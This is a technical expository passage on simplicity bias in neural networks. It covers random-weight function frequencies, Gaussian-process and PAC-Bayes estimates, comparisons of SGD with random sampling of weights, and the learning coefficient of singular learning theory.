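Valle Pérez and colleagues counted how often random weights produced each function in a network with 7 Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one Boolean output. The units were ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They drew up to $10^{10}$ settings of the weights from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths. The functions' frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample could resolve, whereas if all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no function twice. The choice of distribution had very little effect on the frequencies.

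When the functions are ranked from most to least frequent, Zipf's law fits the frequencies well:

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\ln N_O},\qquad N_O=2^{128},$$

where $r$ is the rank. The formula has no adjustable parameters and gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. Continued to the last rank, it implies that probabilities vary by a factor of about $10^{39}$. This figure is an extrapolation. Ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities below $10^{-10}$, so the experiment covers only about eight of the 39 orders of magnitude.

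In a sample of $10^8$ draws, all the functions with high probability had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and the highest probability at each complexity fell roughly as the bound predicts as complexity increased. The results were similar for Boolean complexity and sensitivity. The researchers left out functions that came up only once, because such a function gets an estimated probability of $10^{-8}$ however rare it is.

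A preference for almost constant functions could produce much of this pattern. To check for this, the researchers trained a smaller network on target functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones, so all had maximum entropy. Test error still rose with the target's Lempel–Ziv complexity. On completely random targets, trained networks did no better than guessing.

For larger networks, counting is impossible because no labelling of a thousand images comes up twice. But as the hidden layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on a fixed set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution, known as a Gaussian process. Valle Pérez and colleagues used this approximation to estimate the probability of each labelling. They drew 250 random settings of the weights of a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how each labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. More probable labellings had a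 lower critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a differently labelled point close by.

The coding-theorem argument is weaker in this case. The map from weights to labels now includes the images, which take millions of bits to describe, while a list of 1,000 labels takes at most a few thousand bits. The map is therefore not simple compared with its outputs, and the argument shows only that likely labellings are simple to describe given the images.

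The same approximation gives the volume $P$ that enters the PAC-Bayes bound. With 10,000 training images and the ten classes merged into two groups, the convolutional network's bound on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was 13.4%, and its true error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5% and the true error was 32.0%. Solving the bound for $P$ gives about $10^{-620}$ for the MNIST labels and $10^{-2875}$ for the CIFAR-10 labels. The average over all possible labellings is about $10^{-3010}$. Both sets of real labels therefore have far more volume than average, but for CIFAR-10 the advantage is so small relative to the number of labels that the bound is barely below the 50% error of random guessing. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the bound was 51.8%, which is worse than guessing.

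### Weakening the bias

These results do not show that simplicity bias causes good predictions, because another property of the same networks might be responsible. A direct test is to change the bias and see whether test error changes. ReLU networks are unsuitable for this because their bias barely depends on the scale of the weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) instead uses tanh networks, with weights drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. When $\sigma_w$ is small, a deep tanh network is in what physicists call the ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. When $\sigma_w$ is large, the network is in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow at each layer and similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs.

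Mingard and colleagues drew $10^8$ random weight settings for ten-layer networks on the 7-bit Boolean problem, with $\sigma_w$ ranging from 1 to 8. The bias weakened as $\sigma_w$ grew, but even at $\sigma_w=8$ they estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

Such a large factor can still be too small, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their total probability is

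$$P(K)\propto2^K\cdot2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, all levels of complexity are equally likely. With $\alpha=0.8$, each simple function is still more likely than each complex one, but functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues found that $P(K)$ was nearly flat at $\sigma_w=1$ and heavily concentrated on complex functions at $\sigma_w=8$. So even with the stronger bias at $\sigma_w=1$, a randomly drawn Boolean network does not usually compute a simple function, though simple functions as a group have a reasonable share of the volume.

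The researchers then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. They used a variant of SGD that picks the examples with the worst recent errors more often. For simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w=8$ made many more errors than those with $\sigma_w=1$. The $\sigma_w=8$ networks usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the function that the $\sigma_w=1$ networks found most often was typically simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

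In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. All learners did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of a learner that sampled functions uniformly grew in proportion to the limit. The error of networks with $\sigma_w=1$ hardly changed, because their prior already gave complex functions little probability.

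The same pattern appeared on images. In tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and depth, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels narrowed the gap between the more and less biased networks, as one would expect if simplicity bias helps only with simple targets.

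One weakness of the design is that $\sigma_w$ sets both the prior and the starting weights for training. Some of the extra error could therefore come from large starting weights changing how gradient descent behaves. However, Mingard and colleagues report that a Gaussian-process calculation, which uses no gradient training, closely matched their results on the Boolean problem. Whether SGD follows the prior in general is a separate empirical question.

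### Activation functions and other components

Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias, as the difference between ReLU and tanh shows. Teney and colleagues compared many architectures by drawing random weights and evaluating each network on a regular grid of points. With two inputs and one output, the result is a grayscale image of the function. They measured the function's complexity by the average frequency of the waves needed to build it, the average order of the polynomials needed, and Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

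Almost all random ReLU networks gave smooth functions of low complexity, whatever their depth and weight size. This result is stronger than the nearly flat $P(K)$ of Mingard and colleagues, probably because a smooth surface over two inputs differs greatly from a Boolean function of seven inputs. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. One reason is that scaling a ReLU's input by a positive constant only scales its output by the same constant, which is not true of a tanh unit.

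Other components also affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity very low for every type of unit and at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals by one another, as attention layers do in transformers (the architecture behind current language models), raised complexity even in ReLU networks. Network width had no effect on complexity. Transformers with random weights also produced simple sequences, and how simple these were depended on the choice of components.

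Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its first layer was a fixed, full set of sine waves, and only their strengths and phases could be adjusted. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was useless in practice. Among ordinary architectures, the complexity of random networks correlated strongly with that of trained ones, which suggests that training does not erase the bias of the map from weights to functions. On modular arithmetic, however, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, architectures with a bias towards higher complexity generalised better.

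### Simple functions with low probability

Modular arithmetic can be written in one line of code, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but Teney and colleagues describe it as complex because its output varies rapidly with its input. Random networks can almost never compute such a function without violating the coding-theorem bound. The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it sets no minimum probability for a simple one. Dingle and colleagues say this explicitly, and *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a signature of simplicity bias.

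The bound therefore cannot distinguish neural networks from methods that overfit, because the argument for it also applies to high-degree polynomials, the textbook example of overfitting. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with independent standard Gaussian coefficients can label each point between −1 and 1 by its sign. Here too, the map from coefficients to labels is simple, and so are its likely outputs. By Mark Kac's formula, the sign changes on average only about 2.5 times in the whole interval, and about 0.35 times between −0.5 and 0.5. A pattern of alternating labels in equal stripes 0.1 wide is just as easy to describe, but random coefficients practically never produce it.

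Simple functions with probabilities far below the bound rarely come up, even taken together. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. In outline, suppose the inputs are strings of $n$ bits and an output $x$ has probability $2^{-K(x)-d}$, which is $d$ bits below the bound. Then about $2^{n-K(x)-d}$ inputs produce $x$. We can describe any of these inputs by describing $x$, which takes $K(x)$ bits, and giving the input's position in the list of inputs that produce $x$, which takes another $n-K(x)-d$ bits. The total is $n-d$ bits, apart from constants. Only a fraction of about $2^{-d}$ of all inputs have such a short description, so the outputs that lie $d$ or more bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about $2^{-d}$.

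A random draw is therefore likely to give a function near the bound, but this does not help a learner whose target is one of the improbable functions. The guess-and-check bound on the error is roughly $\ln(1/p)/n$ for $n$ examples. By this bound, a target with a complexity of 20 bits and a volume $p$ of $2^{-20}$ needs about 1,400 examples to bring the error down to 1%. An equally simple target with a volume of only $2^{-120}$ needs about 8,300.

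Sampling experiments do not show how many simple functions have very low probability. A function with probability $10^{-20}$ will not appear among $10^8$ draws, so it will be missing from any plot of the sampled functions. Finding such functions would require listing simple functions in advance and estimating the volume of weight space that produces each one.

The success of neural networks suggests that they give a reasonable volume to more of the useful simple functions than polynomials do, but the bound does not explain why. Something like Hubinger's count of programs, which favors short programs because they leave most bits free, may apply to networks. If a simple function needs only a few units, the remaining weights can vary widely without changing the output, whereas every coefficient of a polynomial affects its value at almost every point. The learning coefficient in singular learning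 theory measures something closely related to the number of weights a function leaves free. The coding theorem does not provide this number, and a function like parity, whose output depends on every input bit, may leave few weights free even though its program is short.

### Simplicity and the amount of data

A simplicity bias does not fix which function a learner will choose, because a complex function that fits better can win once there are enough data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this trade-off with the minimum description length principle, which recommends the model that allows the shortest total description of the data. To transmit $N$ labels to someone who already has the inputs, one first describes a model $p$ in $L(p)$ bits and then uses its predictions to encode the labels. Let $D(p)$ be the average number of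 extra bits per label compared with using the true probabilities. An ideal compressor then chooses the model that minimises

$$L(p)+N\,D(p).$$

The total description length is a free energy in bits. If a model's prior probability is $2^{-L(p)}$, the model with the shortest total description also has the highest posterior probability.

The number of bits needed to describe a model is fixed, while the number lost to its errors grows with $N$, so the best choice changes as data accumulate. When classifying photographs of birds as water birds or land birds, for example, the background is an easy clue that often agrees with the label. Suppose a model that uses the background takes 100 bits to describe and loses 0.5 bits per label, while a model that uses the bird's shape takes 2,100 bits and loses 0.1 per label. Their totals are equal at $2000/0.4=5{,}000$ examples, after which the shape model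 is better. A third model might also infer where each photograph was taken and use what is typical of that place. If it takes 12,100 bits and loses nothing, it becomes the best choice after 100,000 examples.

With fewer than 5,000 examples, the ideal compressor relies on the background. Between 5,000 and 100,000, it relies on the bird's shape, which still predicts well in new places. With more than 100,000, it relies on details of the places in the training set. Relying on the background or on these details can fail when the photographs come from somewhere new. More data can therefore improve or worsen predictions under changed conditions, and simplicity bias can cause or prevent a bad shortcut.

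Marty and colleagues tested this account on a modified version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colours. The task is to decide whether a digit is smaller or greater than 5. Each image contains three clues: the shape of the digit, a colour whose relation to the label varies between environments, and a small watermark in the rightmost column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns specific to the environment. The researchers can adjust each clue's reliability separately. They can also make the watermark more complex by enlarging the bank, because a learner that uses the watermark then has to memorise more patterns.

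Researchers estimated the description length of each candidate model with prequential coding, which encodes each label using a learner trained on the earlier ones. A feature that takes many examples to learn therefore gets a long description. As the training set grew, the features that the networks relied on changed in the order the compression account predicted.

This is evidence about the effect of data size, but it does not test the bias of the parameter-function map separately. Marty and colleagues note that a model's description length depends on the learning algorithm, which can build in prior knowledge of the task. A feature could therefore have a short description because random weights often compute it or because gradient descent finds it quickly, and the benchmark does not distinguish between these causes.

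## Does gradient training choose functions as random sampling would?

A trained network may compute a function because random weights often compute it, or because gradient descent reaches it easily from most starting points. Researchers separate these causes by comparing trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. If the trained and random networks behave alike, the error bound for the random networks is also informative about the trained ones. In some experiments with thousands of correctly labelled examples, they make very similar predictions, but with a few dozen examples the trained networks predict much better.

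### Two probabilities for one function

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, by Mingard, Valle Pérez, Skalse and Louis, gives two probabilities to every function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. The first, $P_B(f\mid S)$, is the chance that random weights compute $f$, given that they fit $S$. This is the Bayesian posterior for a likelihood of 1 or 0, and guess and check samples from it exactly. The second is the chance that training ends at $f$ when the starting weights $w_0$ come from a distribution $p$:

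$$P_{SGD}(f\mid S)=\int \Pr(\text{training from }w_0\text{ on }S\text{ ends at }f)\,p(w_0)\,dw_0.$$

$P_B$ depends on the volume of weights that compute $f$, while $P_{SGD}$ depends on the basin of attraction of $f$, which is the set of starting points from which training leads to $f$.

Suppose only two functions fit the data, and the weights that compute them fill 1% and 0.1% of weight space. Random sampling then picks the first function ten times as often as the second. But if training from the other 98.9% of weight space leads to each function equally often, training picks each about half the time. In a real network, nearly all starting weights fail to fit the data, so the definitions alone don't guarantee that a function is as likely under training as under random sampling.

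### How to estimate them

The researchers used two-class tasks and identified each function with its labels on a small test set, usually of 100 images. There are $2^{100}\approx1.3\times10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images, and a large network can produce any of them while fitting the training set. To estimate $P_{SGD}$, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counted how often each labelling of the test images came up. They normally stopped each run after the first epoch that ended with no training errors.

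Guess and check cannot estimate $P_B$ at this scale, because random weights almost never fit 10,000 labels. The researchers instead used the Gaussian-process approximation, which treats the outputs of an infinitely wide network as jointly Gaussian. The architecture and the inputs determine the covariances. Let $K_{SS}$ hold those among the training inputs, $K_{EE}$ those among the test inputs, and $K_{ES}$ those between the two sets. If $y$ is the list of training labels, coded as −1 and 1, and the outputs may miss these labels by Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then the outputs on the test inputs are also Gaussian, with mean and covariance

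$$\mu=K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \Sigma=K_{EE}-K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{SE}.$$

Each draw from this distribution gives one labelling, once we replace every output by its sign. No gradient training is involved.

This method differs from guess and check in two ways. First, its network is infinitely wide, whereas the trained networks mostly had hidden layers of 1,024 units. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation therefore does not apply to practical networks. Second, the formula requires training outputs close to −1 or 1, whereas guess and check requires only the right sign. For networks trained with cross-entropy loss, the researchers also required only the right sign, but that posterior has no exact formula, so they had to approximate it further.

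### Agreement on clean data

The main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained with squared-error loss on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. Across a million runs, the trained networks had an average test error of 1.88%. A million draws from the Gaussian process had an average error of 1.61%. The two samples had 913 labellings in common, which made up 97.70% of the trained sample and 99.96% of the random one. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of each sample. A common labelling's frequencies in the two samples typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

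Such concentration requires a strong bias. More than half of all possible labellings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in $10^{25}$ gets three or fewer wrong. Yet almost all the labellings that either method produces get three or fewer wrong.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* reports strong correlations between a labelling's probability under random sampling and its probability under training for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The correlations were reasonable for a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on radar data about the ionosphere. On MNIST, the correlation tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image, made the best labelling found on Fashion-MNIST more probable under both random sampling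 and training.

The researchers also compared both samples with the neural tangent kernel, a theoretical model of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. The labellings it produced covered only 65.8% of the trained sample. Random sampling therefore described the trained networks better than this idealised model did.

However, the close match between frequencies is less informative than it looks, because two quite different learners could produce it merely if the same images were hard for both. The same paper found that some test images are much harder than others and that errors on different images are nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is roughly a product of separate probabilities, one per image. Suppose one method gets three hard images wrong 30%, 10% and 1% of the time, another gets them wrong 40%, 8% and 2% of the time, and both get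 every other image right. The probabilities of the eight possible labellings then range from 62% to 0.03% for the first method, and the second method's probability for each labelling is within a factor of three of the first's.

The comparison also covers only labellings common enough to appear in a sample. The researchers calculated $P_B$ for labellings with many errors and found that it fell roughly exponentially as errors increased, but they could only conjecture that $P_{SGD}$ does the same. All the tasks with clean labels were fairly easy, with average errors below 6%. The paper suggests that training itself may have a larger effect on harder tasks.

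### Batch size and optimiser

$P_B$ does not depend on the batch size, the learning rate or the optimiser, so it cannot explain differences between training runs that vary only in these settings. On the odd-or-even task, the researchers trained the same fully connected network with cross-entropy loss and Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. The average test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images, 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and gave the most common labellings almost the same frequencies as with batches of 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches improved generalisation instead.

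The distribution over labellings also depended on the optimiser. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. All four distributions correlated well with $P_B$.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* treats why large networks generalise at all and how tuning improves them as separate questions, and offers $P_B$ as an answer only to the first. An increase in error from 1.13% to 2.67% is small compared with the 50% error of random guessing, but it more than doubles the number of mistakes, which matters to anyone who uses the network.

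### Guess and check with finite networks

With very small training sets, researchers can run guess and check directly, without assuming infinite width. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this and also tested Pattern Search, which tries changes to the weights without calculating gradients. Both methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of the volume than those that generalise badly. If so, a special bias of SGD would be at most a secondary cause of good generalisation.

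In part of their argument, Chiang and colleagues compared networks with the same loss. Scaling up a layer's weights in a ReLU network enlarges the outputs without changing the classification, and once every label is right, larger outputs lower the cross-entropy loss. They therefore divided each network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms before computing the loss. (The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Among networks with similar normalised loss, those from SGD and those from guess and check had similar test accuracy.

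Peleg and Hein repeated these experiments and concluded that the starting weights had limited SGD's performance. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the outputs large. If the correct class leads by 20, for example, the cross-entropy loss is about $2\times10^{-9}$, and its gradient is just as small. SGD then nearly stops as soon as it fits the training data, even if some examples are still close to the boundary between the classes.

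Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, that fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales each layer's weights according to the layer's number of inputs, SGD averaged 96.3%. Guess and check stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer does not change how a random ReLU network classifies images.

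Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted all the training data. In nearly every case, further training improved test accuracy. They conclude that networks as good as those SGD finds take up only a small part of the volume of weight space that fits the training data.

Some of this advantage may come from the loss rather than from SGD. Guess and check accepts every network that gets all the training labels right, while cross-entropy keeps falling as a network moves its decision boundary further from the examples. A random sampler weighted towards low cross-entropy, with limits on the size of the weights, would also favour networks with boundaries far from the examples. The experiment shows that training differs from $P_B$ as defined by correct labels, but it does not rule out that training behaves like sampling from a posterior based on the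 training loss.

Peleg and Hein's other objection concerns comparisons between networks of different widths. The Frobenius norm tends to grow with width even when a layer has the same effect on its input. For example, an identity matrix leaves every signal unchanged, but its Frobenius norm is 2 with four units and 10 with a hundred. Dividing by this norm makes a wide network's outputs look too small and its loss too high. If we match wide and narrow networks by normalised loss, the wide ones may really have larger margins, meaning their examples lie further from the class boundary.

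With the Frobenius normalisation, guess and check appeared to improve with width. It appeared to get worse with width when Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by its largest gradient with respect to the input over all training and test images, a measure of how quickly the output can change as an image changes. They therefore based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which requires no normalisation.

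### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein tested three types of network on pairs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classes, with at most 32 training images. Widening the networks improved SGD's test accuracy, but guess and check's accuracy stayed roughly constant, and so did the probability that random weights fit the training set. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore came from training. The narrowest network could also generalise well when trained on 400 images, which it still fitted perfectly, so it had good weight settings that SGD did not find with smaller training sets.

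Adding layers made guess and check worse, and made SGD either worse or no better. Random weights in deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data. Because depth affected both methods similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute its effect to the architecture. They expect deeper networks to do better with more data, as practice with SGD suggests.

The matrix-recovery theorems of Alexander and colleagues differ on both counts, showing that guess and check gets worse with width and, in the linear case, better with depth. They describe the width result as the first proof that guess and check does worse than gradient descent on a standard test problem, and their experiments confirm the contrast between width and depth.

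Part of the difference is due to the task. In matrix recovery with very wide linear networks, $K_{ES}$ in the Gaussian formula is effectively zero, so the measurements carry no information about the rest of the matrix. For images, $K_{ES}$ is not zero, because a random network tends to give similar outputs for similar images. An infinitely wide network can therefore do well on MNIST even though it fails at matrix recovery.

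Depth also changes the prior, for better or worse depending on the target. It improves the prior for low-rank matrices, but for distinguishing digits, Peleg and Hein's deeper networks had a less suitable prior than their shallow ones. The volume hypothesis can therefore be true for some combinations of architecture and task but not for others.

### Measuring volume with larger training sets

The number of tries that guess and check needs rises steeply with the number of examples. A random labelling of 32 images into two classes is correct about once in four billion tries. Random networks often do better, but the method is still impractical for a few hundred images. Physicists have the same difficulty when they estimate how many states of a material have a given rare energy, and they have developed methods that avoid waiting for such states to appear by chance.

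Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, used a method from molecular simulation, treating a network's weights as the coordinates of atoms and its loss as their potential energy. For each combination of training loss and test performance, they estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of the corresponding region of weight space. At a given low training loss, the test performance with the highest entropy is the one a random draw would most probably have.

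They applied the method to arithmetic, tabular data, image recognition and language modelling, with networks of up to a million weights. High-entropy networks generally did at least as well as those that SGD found. But the advantage was smaller in wide networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one of the tasks. Practical networks are usually wide, so the result gives only limited support for the volume hypothesis in practice.

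Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained why Peleg and Hein had reached the opposite conclusion from Yang and colleagues. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images, using networks whose weights are each −1 or 1. A network with $N$ such weights has $2^N$ possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. With $D$ training images, the settings that fit perfectly have $A=D$, so guess and check would most probably reach the test accuracy given by the $Q$ that maximizes $g(D,Q)$.

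The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates $g$ by a random walk through the weight settings. At each step, it proposes to flip a few weights and computes the new counts $A'$ and $Q'$. It accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right).$$

If $g$ were exactly right, the walk would visit every pair of counts equally often, because the penalty on each pair would be proportional to its number of settings. The true $g$ is unknown, so the algorithm starts with an estimate of 1 for every pair. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor $f$, initially $e\approx2.718$, which makes a return to that pair less likely.

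For example, suppose one pair has a million times as many settings as another. At first, the walk spends nearly all its time at the larger pair. Once it has visited the larger pair about 14 more times than the smaller one, the ratio between the two estimates is $e^{14}\approx1.2$ million, and the walk visits both about equally often. When the visit counts for all pairs are nearly equal, the algorithm resets them and replaces $f$ by its square root, which makes later corrections finer. It stops when $f$ is extremely close to 1.

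The estimates are relative, but they are enough to find the most common test accuracy. *Density of States in Neural Networks* (2025), by Mele and colleagues, had already used the algorithm to count weight settings at each training loss. Adding test accuracy makes it possible to test the volume hypothesis.

Pakman and colleagues searched only settings with at most five training errors and test accuracies in a limited range around the peak. They split this range into overlapping regions, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours. For comparison, they trained the same networks with a method that stores real-valued weights, rounds them to −1 or 1 to compute outputs, and updates the real values with gradients.

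The table gives their test accuracies in per cent on the ten-class task, first for random sampling and then for gradient descent on the full training set. The base network has 75,958 weights, the deeper one 76,282 and the wider one 151,862.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
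| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base network on MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent shrank from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of training dominates when data are scarce and that volume becomes more important as data accumulate. With more data, the networks that fit the training data also varied less in test accuracy.

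The gap never closes, though, and it does not always shrink. For the deeper network on MNIST, it was 8.3 points with 300 images and 12.6 with 600, although gradient descent's results varied by several points between runs. With SGD on small batches instead of the full training set, the gap grew from 300 to 600 images in three of the six cases. In all six, gradient descent with 300 images beat random sampling with 600.

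On MNIST, gradient descent's advantage over random sampling shrank in percentage points as the number of images grew, but the ratio of errors rose for the base network. With 30 images, this network made 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under gradient descent, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, even if one method remains far better. On Fashion-MNIST, both the gap and the ratio fell, with the base network's ratio going from 1.7 to 1.4.

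Data size alone is also unlikely to explain the disagreement between studies. In the ionosphere experiment of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, training and random sampling gave similar average errors, 4.59% and 5.41%, with only 301 training examples. That task had two classes and 34 input features, and the random sampler assumed an infinitely wide network with real-valued weights. Pakman and colleagues, whose experiments differ in all these respects, say that their binary networks are not meant to model modern large-scale training. Nobody has yet compared training with exact random sampling on the same real-valued networks while varying only the number of examples, from 30 to 10,000.

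### Correlation and cause

Even a perfect match between $P_B$ and $P_{SGD}$ would not show that training works by random sampling. Suppose a linear model has two weights, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, and the data require that $w_1+w_2=2$. The squared error depends only on the sum, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. It brings the sum to 2 and leaves the difference $w_1-w_2$ at its starting value. Under the prior, the sum and the difference are independent, so conditioning on a sum of 2 also leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged, and gives the same distribution over weights as gradient descent.

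Gradient descent therefore produces an exact sample from the posterior, without searching the space of solutions or adding noise to its steps. All the randomness comes from the starting weights, so starting from zero gives only the posterior mean. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* cites a 2017 proof by Matthews and colleagues that the same correspondence holds for linear regression in general.

For nonlinear networks, the paper offers only a heuristic argument. If one function has vastly more volume than another, its basin of attraction is probably larger, because a search is more likely to run into a large target first. The paper compares this to the evolution of RNA molecules, where the shapes that random sequences form most often are also those evolution tends to find first. Under this account, volume influences which function training finds, but training need not visit functions in proportion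 to their volume or settle into a stable distribution.

The match shows that good predictions on tasks like the MNIST one do not require gradient descent. Replacing training with the Gaussian-process sampler left the error about the same, so the architecture, the prior and the data were enough. Training may still be biased, for instance toward functions with large margins, and these may also have large volume. A bias toward either property would then be enough to explain the result, and the correlation could not show which bias was responsible.

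Experiments are more informative when they change either the prior or the path that training takes and hold the other fixed. When Peleg and Hein rescaled the starting weights, the probability that a random ReLU network gives a particular classification stayed the same, but SGD's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.3%, so the difference must come from training. Max-pooling changes both the prior and the training path, so the increase in both probabilities does not show that one caused the other.

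The two methods can also give different results when labels are noisy. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* reports an MNIST experiment in which the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, which made the differences in volume between functions much smaller. The average test error was 5.80% for random sampling and 13.4% for trained networks. The labellings that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random sample but only 24.3% of the trained one, so training still found nearly all the high-volume functions but usually ended at functions absent from the random sample. The researchers' explanation is that volume predicts the result of training only when volumes differ enough to outweigh everything else that affects the result.

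## The free energy formula of singular learning theory

Balasubramanian's expansion shows that each weight in a regular statistical model adds $\frac12\log n$ to the free energy after $n$ examples. (All logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.) A model with $d$ weights therefore has a penalty of $\frac d2\log n$, the same as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Levine explains that the posterior concentrates in a ball around the best weights. The ball's radius shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so its prior volume shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$, and minus the logarithm of that volume grows like $\frac d2\log n$.

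For neural networks, the BIC gives absurd results. For the small Inception network of the random-label experiment, the penalty would be about 8.9 million. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes for all 50,000 training images gives a negative log-likelihood of only $50{,}000\times\ln10\approx115{,}000$, so the BIC ranks random guessing far above a network with 86% test accuracy.

The derivation requires that different weights give different predictions and that the average loss has positive curvature in every direction at its minimum. A model that breaks either condition is singular. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. The best weights then form curves or surfaces, and the posterior never shrinks to a small ball around a single point.

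The redundancy varies from point to point, so we can't count the remaining directions and use the BIC with a smaller $d$, as we could if it were the same everywhere. For example, a network that computes $w_1w_2x$ gives the zero function whenever either weight is zero. These solutions form two lines that cross at the origin, where we can change either weight without changing the function, but not both at once. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, the mathematician Daniel Murfet describes such differences in degeneracy as central to singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, which replaces $d/2$ with a number that depends on the geometry of the solutions.

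### The volume of nearly optimal weights

Let $L(w)$ be the average loss on unlimited fresh data, $w_0$ a setting that minimises it, and $K(w)=L(w)-L(w_0)$ the excess loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the share of the prior with excess loss at most $\epsilon$. Under the conditions of the theory, as $\epsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

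The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. A small $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases. In a regular model, the nearly optimal weights fill an ellipsoid with axes proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$.

Take two weights, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of $\epsilon=10^{-4}$. If $K=w_1^2+w_2^2$, the nearly optimal weights fill a quarter of a disc of radius 0.01, which has area

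$$V(\epsilon)=\frac{\pi\epsilon}{4}\approx0.00008.$$

If instead $K=w_1^2w_2^2$, the condition is $w_1w_2\le0.01$. The region hugs both axes, and its area is

$$V(\epsilon)=\sqrt\epsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\log\frac1\epsilon\right)\approx0.056.$$

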